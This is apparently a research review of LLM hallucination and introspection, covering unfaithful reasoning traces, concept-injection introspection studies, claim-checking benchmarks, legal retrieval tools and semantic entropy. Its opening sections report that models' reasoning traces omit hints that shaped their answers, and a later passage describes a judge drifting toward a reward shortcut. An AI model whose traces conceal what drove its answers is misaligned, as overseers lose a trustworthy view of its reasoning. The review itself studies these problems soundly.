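Unlike an explanation written afterwards, a reasoning trace can influence the answer because it comes first. For example, a model that writes out the carried digits in an addition problem may depend on those written steps. But a trace can leave out other things that influenced the answer.

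Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 with models prompted to write out their reasoning. In one test, they rearranged the example questions in the prompt so that the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and justified that choice with reasoning that did not mention the pattern.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They added a hint about the answer to each question. When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent.

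Both models are old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models, but there is no strong reason to assume that newer traces are more complete. The drop in incriminating information in GPT-6 Astra's traces could mean that the model does fewer incriminating things, or that its traces leave more of them out.

When a trace leaves out a hint, the omission also doesn't show why. The model may have been unable to report the hint, or training may have taught it to write tidy justifications that leave such things out. Either way, a trace that contains "according to the guideline" is weak evidence that the answer came from the guideline. A better test is to change the guideline and see whether the answer changes, which is essentially what Chen and colleagues did with their hints.

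### How people explain their choices

People also give confident but mistaken accounts of their own behaviour. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described shoppers who chose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory about why someone would act that way, and that an observer could supply the same theory just as well.

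Johansson, Hall and colleagues later studied what they called choice blindness. They showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch. Many gave reasons, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

Lindsey ran a somewhat similar test on Claude Opus 4.1. He gave the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, then wrote the model's reply himself, using a random word such as "bread". In the next turn he asked the model whether it had meant to say that word, and it usually replied that the word was an accident.

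He then repeated the test, but added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it processed the original sentence. This made the model less likely to deny choosing the word, and in the examples he gives, it made up a reason for choosing it. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word did not have this effect, and neither did adding the "bread" pattern after the reply.

This is good evidence that the model's answer depended partly on its earlier activations and not just on the text. But the check only distinguishes words the model generated from words someone else inserted. The model generates an invented dose itself, and its earlier activations made that dose likely, so the dose would presumably pass a check like this.

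The comparison with people is limited in other ways too. A person's memory of making a choice fades and can't be replayed, but a model's earlier activations remain available as long as the text does, so its mistaken explanation needn't be a failure of memory. People also have some experience of their own states when they learn to describe them, whereas a model learns from descriptions of people's states. The human experiments therefore show how convincing a false explanation can be, but not why a model produces one.

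### What counts as introspection?

Researchers disagree about whether models can introspect, partly because they define introspection differently. Comșa and Shanahan use a deliberately undemanding definition, in which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report.

Their example is temperature, the randomness setting. They set it low and asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate whether it was high or low. The model pointed out that its recent responses had been consistent and unsurprising, and estimated that the temperature was relatively low. They count this as introspection, because the temperature shaped the text and the text shaped the estimate. (With a high temperature and the same prompt, the model replied that it had no such setting.)

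Lindsey's definition would exclude this example. It requires a report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes, without that influence passing through the model's own output. The model must also register the state in some way before putting it into words. A model that says "love" because someone has stimulated the pattern for "love" hasn't necessarily registered anything.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, describe another proposal, by Song and colleagues, that a model has privileged access to its own state only if its report is more reliable than any method that takes as little computation and is available to someone else. Singh and colleagues accept privileged access as a requirement for introspection but think it isn't enough. They also require the model to represent something about its own representations, such as "this answer was a guess".

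| Work | What a report needs | Does the temperature estimate count? |
|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Accuracy and a causal link to the state | Yes |
| Lindsey | Also, a link that doesn't run through the model's output, and prior recognition of the state | No |
| Song and colleagues | Greater reliability than an outsider could achieve at the same cost | No, since an outsider could read the same text |
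| Singh and colleagues | Privileged access and a representation of the model's own representations | No |

If a model can find the guesses in its own text only by rereading it, another model could do the same. Asking the model itself is more useful only if it has information that the text doesn't contain, so privileged access is the most relevant standard.

Early evidence that models can introspect was mixed. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted itself better than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour did. But Lindsey relates an objection from Song and colleagues, who found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones. A model is most similar to itself, so its advantage may come from that similarity rather than from introspection.

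In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) asked models about the grammar of sentences and compared the answers with the probabilities that the models gave those sentences. They found no sign that a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a very similar model.

### Detecting an injected concept

A more direct test is to change a model's activations and ask whether it notices. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". The difference is a pattern that represents bread. He told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations, added such a pattern in some trials, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought and what the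 thought was about.

A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent reply, reported an injection before mentioning the injected word, and identified the concept. The order matters because a model that has already written about bread could infer from its own text that "bread" was injected. In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

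Other researchers have since tried variations on open models:

- Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts.
- Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of the model that produce the report.
- Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected the concept only during the first turn of a conversation and removed it before asking, so the model had to use its cache.
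- Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, changed one of ten tokens or none, and asked which one.
- Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, changed one of nine sentences and asked which one.

| Study | Model | Task | Success with a change (%) | False alarms without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | Notice and name the concept | About 20 | 0 in 100 trials |
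| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Notice | 3.6–53.9, depending on layer | 0 in 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Notice and name | 1.3–13.9 | 0 in 30 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Notice | About 39 | 0% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Notice an earlier injection | 0.3 | 0.2% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | The same, with an explanatory document | Notice an earlier injection | 39.9 | 0.8% |
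| Zou and colleagues | Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters | Choose among ten tokens or "none" | 44–66 on average | 11–37% |
| Rubin and colleagues | OLMo 3 32B, base model | Choose among nine sentences | 89.6 | Not applicable |

The tasks differ too much to rank the models by their success rates. Lindsey's figure comes from the best layer and strength he found, Lederman and Mahowald leave out incoherent replies, and Zou and colleagues tested only the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report the probability of "yes" rather than a count of replies. The zero false-alarm counts are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a model with a true false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would have about a one in five chance of raising none in 30 trials.

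Still, Lindsey's and Lederman and Mahowald's results are hard to attribute to chance, and a general bias towards "yes" doesn't fully explain them. Lindsey found that injections didn't make Claude answer "yes" to unrelated questions. Lederman and Mahowald found more of a bias in Qwen. At one of its best settings, an injection led Qwen to report feeling that it had hands in 29 per cent of trials, and to agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3 per cent. Both rates were lower than the rate at which Qwen reported an injection into itself at that layer. At many other layers, however, Qwen was just as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself.

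### That something is odd, but not what

Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something unusual has happened, but not what it was. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama 3.1 405B's most common wrong guess. If the models could partly read the injected concept, their wrong guesses should resemble it rather than default to the same word.

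Two further experiments support this. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often, but mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. So the correct names seem to come largely from the injection pushing the model towards the word as it writes. Wrong guesses also tended to come earlier in the reply than right ones. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, because the model detects something real and then makes up a story about its content.

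Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more sensitivity to content. They asked their model to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. Under the best prompt, its internal predictions identified "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time and "death" 89 per cent, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that this method doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from simply being more inclined to choose its name.

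Singh and colleagues doubt that the models detect injections specifically. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but they injected nothing into its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these trials as injections. When the researchers offered "manipulation of the text" as a third answer, the models still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart. They conclude that the models' reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. They couldn't test the Claude models Lindsey used, because outsiders can't change those models' activations.

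Zou and colleagues respond that detecting an anomaly inside oneself is a form of introspection, provided the report depends on the internal change. This dispute is largely about definitions, and for hallucinations it matters more what the detector responds to. A detector of odd activations could pick up a pattern for "bread" in the middle of an unrelated conversation because the pattern is out of place. The same detector could work perfectly and still miss an invented dose of 50 mg, because that is the kind of thing that usually appears in that context.

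### From memory or from the document?

A study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues comes much closer to testing whether a model can say where a claim came from. They gave models a context that contradicted a known fact, for example by implying that the capital of France was Rome. They measured how strongly the activations favoured the remembered answer and the supplied one, and sorted each measurement into one of three levels. They then showed the model 30 labelled examples and asked it to predict the levels in new cases. Llama 3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time for the remembered answer and 54 per cent for the supplied one, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing.

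That may not show that a model can report where its answers come from. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on just the names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the rest of the prompt or any later activations. It scored 50 and 55 per cent, and for Gemma 3 27B it beat the model by 8 or 9 points on each measure.

The comparison shows that names alone contain enough information to explain the models' scores, though it doesn't show that the classifier is better at the task, because the classifier probably had more examples to learn from. Models may, for instance, rely more on memory when a place is famous, and a model can learn that pattern without examining its own activations. Singh and colleagues found the same problem in another test, by Ji-An and colleagues. When Singh's team made the labels arbitrary, so that the meaning of the input no longer helped, a model's accuracy fell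 almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

These results mean that a model could correctly answer "Did that come from the document?" by making an educated guess based on what the claim is about. They don't prove that models lack access to the source of a claim.

### Four reasons for a missing flag

At least four explanations are possible when a model states a guess without flagging it and later can't identify it as a guess. They call for different remedies, and researchers could use different evidence to tell them apart.

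| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| No signal exists | Probes can't distinguish the guess from a supported claim, even at the words of the claim |
| The later answer can't reach the signal | A probe works at the words of the claim but fails where the model reports on it |
| Training never taught the model to report the signal | A probe works where the model reports, the report ignores the signal, and training on some topics fixes this on others |
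| Training discouraged the report | Removing a learned refusal makes accurate reports more common, without any training on the task |

A signal is most likely to be absent when the error is a popular misconception or otherwise comes from a strong association. A probe's failure to find a signal is only weak evidence that none exists, because a better probe might find one.

A model can lose access to a signal because the software deleted its reasoning trace. This is easy to test by asking about the same answers with the trace kept and with it removed. Distance alone need not erase a signal. Rubin and colleagues made large changes to activations in untrained networks with random parameters. A probe could still locate the change 256 tokens later in 21.5 per cent of cases, compared with 10.9 per cent when there was no change. If an untrained network can carry some of this information, a trained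 one should be able to as well, though a partly remembered fact, such as a birthday, may leave a much weaker signal.

The same study has the clearest example of a signal that a model doesn't report. Early in OLMo's pretraining, a probe could identify the altered sentence 98.3 per cent of the time from the activations at the point where the model would answer. The model itself was right 11.1 per cent of the time, which is chance. By the end of base-model training, the probe scored 99.1 per cent and the model 89.6 per cent. The comparison favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled trials while the model had none. When the researchers made the change at a higher layer, the finished base model was right only 37.7 per cent of the time.

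Zou and colleagues found a similar separation within the three models they studied. The models have a few "router" attention heads (units that move information between tokens) that help select which position to report, and a larger group of "gate" heads that affect whether the model reports any change at all. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their normal outputs, the models reported changes much less often, even though the router heads still carried the location. Having information and reporting it can therefore depend on different parts of the same model.

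There is also evidence that training discourages models from reporting their internal states. Macar and colleagues removed Gemma's tendency to refuse requests, which they suspected also led it to deny having such states. With weaker injections than in their main test, the detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 per cent. We would expect this pattern if training had discouraged the reports without removing the internal signal, though a model that simply became more willing to answer "yes" might also show it.

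Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found another sign of this. Under injection, the model's internal predictions made "yes" nearly certain a few layers before the end, but its probability fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Their results with different prompts are harder to interpret. Explaining how a model might read its own cache helped the main model a lot when the question described the injection accurately, but with a vaguer question, meaningless filler text worked best. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanation lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, below chance. A prompt that makes reports more common may therefore be doing something other than lifting a restriction on them.

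Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 42 per cent of the time whether or not there was one, so its reports didn't indicate whether an injection had happened. In OLMo, Macar and colleagues found that accurate detection first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, not after training on example answers alone. Post-training seems to have taught the models not to report injections that didn't happen, but also made them too reluctant to report real ones. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, showed that further training can make small models much better at detecting injections.

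These experiments don't settle which explanation applies to the invented dose, because researchers supplied the signal in nearly all of them. A better experiment would use the model's own claims. Researchers could give a model a document, have it write an answer that draws on both the document and its training, and then ask it to label each claim as coming from the document, memory or a guess. They could check the labels by editing the document to see which claims change, and by repeating the question to see which claims vary at random.

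Researchers could then compare the model's labels with those of a second model that saw only the text, and with those of a probe trained on the first model's activations. If the first model's labels were more accurate than the second's, they would contain information that the text does not. If only the probe did better than the second model, the activations would contain a signal that the first model wasn't reporting. Changing the activations before each claim, as Lindsey did with "bread", would show whether the labels depended on them.

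## How can claims be checked against the input and outside sources?

A reader who has the source can check a claim without asking the model where the claim came from, usually by comparing it with the passage that should support it. Software can now do this fairly well, but good checkers still miss between a fifth and a third of unsupported claims on the main public benchmark.

### Checking a summary claim by claim

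The standard check has three steps, and catching unflagged extrapolation takes a fourth:

1. Split the output into single claims.
2. For each claim, find the passage in the source that it should rest on.
3. Decide whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or is silent.
4. If the passage doesn't support the claim, check whether the wording marks it as a guess, an inference or an assumption.

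The source for the headache trial is still one sentence: "In a trial of 40 adults aged 20 to 35, a drug reduced headaches over four weeks." Suppose a model summarises it like this: "In a four-week trial, 40 middle-aged adults took 50 mg of the drug twice a day. The drug reduces headaches."

| Claim | Closest words in the source | Verdict | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial lasted four weeks | "over four weeks" | Supported | Not needed |
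| 40 adults took the drug | "a trial of 40 adults" | Debatable | No |
| They were middle-aged | "aged 20 to 35" | Contradicted | No |
| They took 50 mg twice a day | None | Silent | No |
| The drug reduces headaches | "a drug reduced headaches" | Silent about anyone outside the trial | No |

The second claim is debatable because some of the 40 may have taken a placebo. The last two are unflagged extrapolations. If the model had written "The drug may also reduce headaches in other people", that sentence would have passed the fourth step as a flagged inference. The benchmarks below don't label flagged inferences separately, so they can't measure this step.

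If the user supplied no document, someone has to search for one first. A verdict of "silent" is then weaker evidence against the claim, because the search may have missed the right document.

### From FActScore to current checkers

Min and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned the first three steps into a score for long answers. If A is the set of claims in answer y, and C is the chosen source, the score is

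f(y) = (1/|A|) Σ 1[C supports a]

Each claim a in A adds 1 to the sum if the source supports it and 0 otherwise, so the score is the share of claims that the source supports. The headache summary scores 40 per cent if the checker accepts that 40 adults took the drug, and 20 per cent if it doesn't. Omissions don't lower the score, so a summary that said only "The trial lasted four weeks" would score 100 per cent.

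*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the method: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source does not conflict with itself. The first two do not hold for the headache summary, because people could disagree about whether the source supports the claim about the placebo, and an invented dose is more dangerous than a wrong trial length.

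Researchers have since trained models specifically for the third step. The main benchmark for these models, LLM-AggreFact, has 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets, in which people have labelled whether a document supports each claim. Its measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading. In one set of news summaries, the articles support 501 of the 558 claims, so a checker that accepted every claim would have an ordinary accuracy of 90 per cent but a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent.

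The best scores have risen slowly. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports 75.9 per cent for GPT-4o, 77.4 for the specialised checker MiniCheck-7B and 78.1 for its own much smaller model. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, November 2026) reports 79.5 per cent for a system that combines three models, equal to the best published rival. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the system, but they froze it before the test and released its predictions.

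Hobbs and Hinson also compared the system with each of its three models, which they do not name, on a sample of 2,992 claims. Models A and B are commercial models that output probabilities instead of text, and Model C is a general-purpose model.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted (%) | Unsupported claims caught (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined system | 82.5 | 77.5 | 80.0 |
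| Model A alone | 89.5 | 67.8 | 78.7 |
| Model B alone | 89.0 | 66.6 | 77.8 |
| Model C alone | 79.7 | 79.5 | 79.6 |

The difference between the combined system and Model C is not statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that the system is more accurate than one strong model asked once.

Balanced accuracy of 80 per cent is also less reassuring when most claims are sound. If 10 of a document's 100 claims were unsupported, the combined system would, at these rates, catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 16 of the other 90. Two-thirds of its warnings would be false alarms.

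Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of text. In the full test, the combined system scored 90.6 per cent on REVEAL, a dataset of reasoning steps, but 60.0 per cent on ExpertQA, which contains answers to experts' questions. The leading rivals scored at most 60.6 per cent on ExpertQA. General-purpose models vary in the same way. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 91.0 on REVEAL and 56.9 on news summaries.

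### Tests of grounded answers

The same kind of check can measure how well models keep to a document. Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding with 1,719 tasks, each with a document and an instruction to answer only from it. Language models judge whether each response properly addresses the request and whether the document supports its claims. A response fails if it contains a single unsupported claim. Because it must also address the request, a model can't pass by writing one safe sentence, as it could under FActScore.

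Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the tasks but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2 per cent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9, GPT-5 with 69.6 and Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the early leader under the old judges, had scored 83.6 per cent, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The judges changed, so the lower scores don't show that models got worse.

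Cheng and colleagues compared the new judges with human ratings of 320 responses. Their published figures imply that the Gemini judge accepted 83 per cent of the grounded responses but rejected only 49 per cent of the ungrounded ones, while GPT-5 accepted 73 per cent and rejected 68 per cent. If those rates held on the leaderboard, a model whose responses were all grounded would score only about 78 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2 per cent could therefore be close to the maximum, and the scores are a poor estimate of how often models go beyond a document.

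The company Vectara publishes hallucination rates for models' summaries of supplied documents. Hobbs and Hinson report that in its October 2026 table, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5 to 19.2 per cent, while GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had 5.6 per cent. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 12.1 per cent, higher than the 7.0 per cent of the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet Argon had the lowest hallucination rate of any model on AA-Omniscience, which tests recall. A model can evidently learn to decline questions it can't answer from memory without getting better at keeping to a document.

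### Where the check goes wrong

Splitting a sentence can change its meaning. "The author claims that this cures cancer" may become "this cures cancer", which wasn't in the model's output. If a split drops "over four weeks" from a careful sentence about the headache trial, the checker will be given an overstatement that the original sentence didn't make. But checking a whole summary at once can miss a wrong detail. In the news summaries, Hobbs and Hinson's combined system was right about 15 claims that Model A got wrong, and 8 of those depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time.

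People also disagree about which inferences a source supports. On WiCE, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia, the combined system accepted 71 per cent of the supported claims, compared with 88 per cent for Model A. In a sample of its errors, it had mostly rejected claims because of fair paraphrasing or trivial missing details, though AI agents read that sample and no person checked their work. A stricter checker catches more extrapolation but also rejects more ordinary rewording. Debatable labels may partly explain the low scores on ExpertQA, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

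A judge can also learn the shortcut of answering "yes" whenever a claim reuses the document's wording. *ThinknCheck* reports a drift towards this in a small model trained with rewards for correct verdicts. The shortcut seriously weakens a judge's ability to catch overgeneralisation. A judge that uses it would probably accept "The drug reduces headaches", because that claim reuses nearly every word of its source.

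A true claim can fail a check against its source. For example, "ibuprofen relieves headaches" would fail if the only source were a headache trial that didn't support it. An editor needs to check the claim against both the trial and outside sources to know whether to correct the claim or replace the citation.

### Does silence count as an error?

Most extrapolations are claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts, so a test that counts only contradictions will miss them. In one set-up in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), GPT-5 answered questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, using passages from a search system. Unsupported or contradicted claims appeared in 36.2 per cent of the answers, but contradicted claims appeared in only 5.3 per cent.

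The exact gap is doubtful. In several other set-ups the contradiction-only rate is the higher of the two, which would be impossible if both rates used the same labels. The choice of rule still matters a great deal, and published tests differ:

| Test | What counts as an error | Would it catch the invented dose? |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Any claim the source doesn't support | Yes |
| LLM-AggreFact | Any claim the document doesn't support | Yes |
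| FACTS Grounding | Any ungrounded claim that needs support | Yes |
| FACTS Multimodal, contradiction check | A claim that contradicts the image, the reference facts or common knowledge | No |
| Das and colleagues, main rate | A contradicted or unsupported claim | Yes |
| Das and colleagues, strict rate | A contradicted claim | No |

FACTS Multimodal tests answers to questions about images. It checks whether each answer includes the essential facts, but this check doesn't penalise extra claims. A model can therefore add plausible but unverified background, as long as it contradicts nothing.

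### Giving the model documents to answer from

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is meant to prevent unsupported claims instead of catching them afterwards. Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question, then puts them in the model's context with the question. If a user asks when a court decided an obscure case, the model can read the year instead of trying to recall it.

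Searching for sources helps because models often guess when they have only partly learned a fact. But the search can return the wrong passage or an outdated one, and even with the right passage, the model can misreport it or rely instead on what it learned in training. HalluHard found the same limit with web search. Most references were sound, but many claims went beyond what they supported.

Law is a good test of retrieval because the companies own large databases of reliable documents. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its tool. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, which a law journal published in 2025, tested that tool and two from Thomson Reuters. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test:

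- 80 on general legal research, including questions from bar exams
- 70 on particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law
- 30 on simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 with a false premise

The researchers scored every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. Another scorer, who hadn't seen the original labels, agreed with them on 85.4 per cent of a sample of 48 answers.

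| Tool | Accurate (%) | Incomplete (%) | Hallucinated (%) | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | 46 |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that when Ask Practical Law AI gave a complete answer, it was no less likely to hallucinate than Westlaw's tool. It hallucinated less often overall because it gave far fewer complete answers.

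GPT-4 hallucinated on 43 per cent of the questions when working without documents, according to *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), a review of the research by the legal website LLRX. Retrieval therefore seems to have helped, but the comparison may overstate how much, because Magesh and colleagues told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have raised its error rate.

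Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had held. Lexis+ AI presented a rule as current law and cited the case that had overturned it. A checker that only looks for matching text could accept the Lexis+ AI citation, because the case does discuss the rule. For this reason, *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation isn't enough and that the authority must support the claim in the right jurisdiction and court and on the right date.

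These tools have newer versions and successors, so the rates are a poor guide to what lawyers use now. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer features for comparing laws across US states. On 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, Westlaw's feature answered 58 per cent correctly and Lexis's 64 per cent. Westlaw's erred mostly by wrongly answering "yes". It found 91 per cent of the provisions in the answer key, but only half of its "yes" answers were correct. Lexis's erred mostly by missing provisions, and found only 29 per cent of them.

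That study measured accuracy, not hallucination, and its answer key was incomplete because government lawyers had missed some laws. When the researchers corrected for this, the measured accuracy of their group's tool rose from 83 to 92 per cent. They didn't make the same correction for the commercial tools, whose true accuracy could also be higher.

Other recent results are more favourable. LLRX reports a test from October 2025 in which specialised legal tools scored 78 to 81 per cent, ChatGPT with web search scored 80 per cent and human lawyers scored 69 per cent. It also describes a randomised trial with 127 law students. Students who used a retrieval tool made about as many hallucination errors as those who used no AI, while those who used a reasoning model without retrieval made more.

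### Removing or changing the evidence

A citation identifies a source but doesn't show whether that source affected the model's answer. A tester can check this by removing the source or changing a detail in it, then asking the same question again.

| Change | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the evidence | The model reports that it is missing | The model noticed, and probably used the evidence before |
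| Remove the evidence | The answer stays the same | The answer did not need the evidence |
| Remove the evidence | The model gives a different definite answer | The evidence affected the first answer, but the model guesses without it |
| Change a detail | The answer changes to match | The model took the detail from the document |
| Change a detail | The answer stays the same | The model relied on something else, such as its training |

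Answers also vary by chance, so the tester should run each version several times. An unchanged answer isn't necessarily wrong. A model can name the capital of France without a document, and it may have read the document anyway.

Removing evidence can show that a test measures less than it seems to. In the mirage study, models kept most of their accuracy without the images. On one group of FACTS questions meant to require a web search, Cheng and colleagues found that Gemini models of the time scored 30 per cent without search and only 38 per cent with it. They then removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

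The test also works on contracts. LLRX describes a study in which researchers blacked out details such as the limit on a company's liability. When asked about the missing details, AI tools made up answers instead of saying they couldn't find them.

The source for the headache summary has no dose to remove, so a tester could instead add one, such as "Participants took 20 mg once a day." If the new summaries give 20 mg, the model uses a stated dose when there is one, and it probably invented the original 50 mg because the source gave no dose.

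Overgeneralisation can pass this test. If the tester changes "reduced headaches" to "increased headaches", the model may change its summary from "The drug reduces headaches" to "The drug increases headaches". The summary depends on the document, but both versions turn a past result into a general claim. To catch this, the tester still has to compare the claim with the passage and count it as an error if the passage neither supports nor contradicts it.

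## What can repeated answers and internal activations reveal?

Tests can catch many invented details even when there is no source to check them against. Some tests repeat the question, because a model that is guessing will often give a different answer. Others examine the model's activations, which may differ between a guess and a well-supported claim. These tests are much weaker on errors that a model repeats every time, and when errors are rare, most of the warnings can be false alarms.

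### Ten answers to one question

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answer varies when someone repeats the question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues set out the method in 2024, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*:

1. Ask the model the question ten times, with the temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A language model puts two answers together if each implies the other. "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" belong together if the question asks for the capital of France.
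3. Find p, the share of the answers in each group, and compute the entropy, H = −Σ p log p.

With natural logarithms, the unit of H is the nat. Ten matching answers give 0 nats, and ten different ones give 2.30. Here are three possible results:

| Ten answers | Calculation | H (nats) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 7, 2 and 1 | 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 | 0.80 | Probably a guess |
| All ten agree and are right | −1 × log 1 | 0 | Correctly passed |
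| All ten agree and are wrong | −1 × log 1 | 0 | Error missed |

The entropy describes the question rather than any single answer, so in the first case the warning also applies to the group of seven, even though that group may well be right.

This simpler version of the method only counts answers, so it works on models available only through a company's API. The full version weights each answer by its probability and performs about as well.

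Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer, scored 0.691, and P(True) scored 0.698. The models, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, are long out of date. Semantic entropy is probably better at finding arbitrary guesses than its score suggests, because the test also counted consistent errors, which the method isn't meant to catch.

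Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. The researchers asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave just 1998. The software put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a guess.

Longer texts need another step. If a model writes a biography a second time, it may cover the person's career instead of their family, which doesn't mean it was unsure about the family. The researchers split each biography into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had the model answer those questions several times. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

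### Cheaper and finer versions

Ten extra answers take about ten times as much computing as one. Kossen and colleagues reduced the computing needed with semantic entropy probes, which predict semantic entropy from the model's activations for a single answer. The probes were somewhat less accurate than repeated sampling.

Another approach is to measure how similar the answers are. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* does this with a kernel, a graded measure of similarity. This should help in cases like the BSkyB date, where two answers are neither identical nor in conflict.

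Neither change helps when every answer contains the same error, and training can produce more errors of that kind. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make a model memorise false answers it produced during training. Once training had reinforced such an answer, the model was less likely to choose "None of the above" when offered that option. Models also retained false answers they had memorised early while memorising new ones. If a memorised answer appears on every attempt, the semantic entropy is zero.

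If asked ten times what dose the participants in the headache trial took, a model that invents the dose may give different answers, such as 50 mg, 20 mg and 100 mg, which semantic entropy will flag. But if the model summarizes the trial ten times and writes "The drug reduces headaches" each time, the entropy is zero, so it doesn't reveal the overstatement.

### Training a probe to spot invented details

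A probe can check an answer as the model writes it, without any repetition. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details:

1. The model writes long answers to prompts that ask for as many specific details as possible.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet searches the web for each detail and labels it as supported or unsupported. Details that it can't settle count as unsupported.
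3. Software records the model's activations at every token, from a layer near the end.
4. A training algorithm fits the classifier p = σ(w·h + b). Here h is the list of activations at a token, w and b are numbers the algorithm learns, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1.
5. The researchers test the probe on answers it hasn't seen, including some on unfamiliar subjects.

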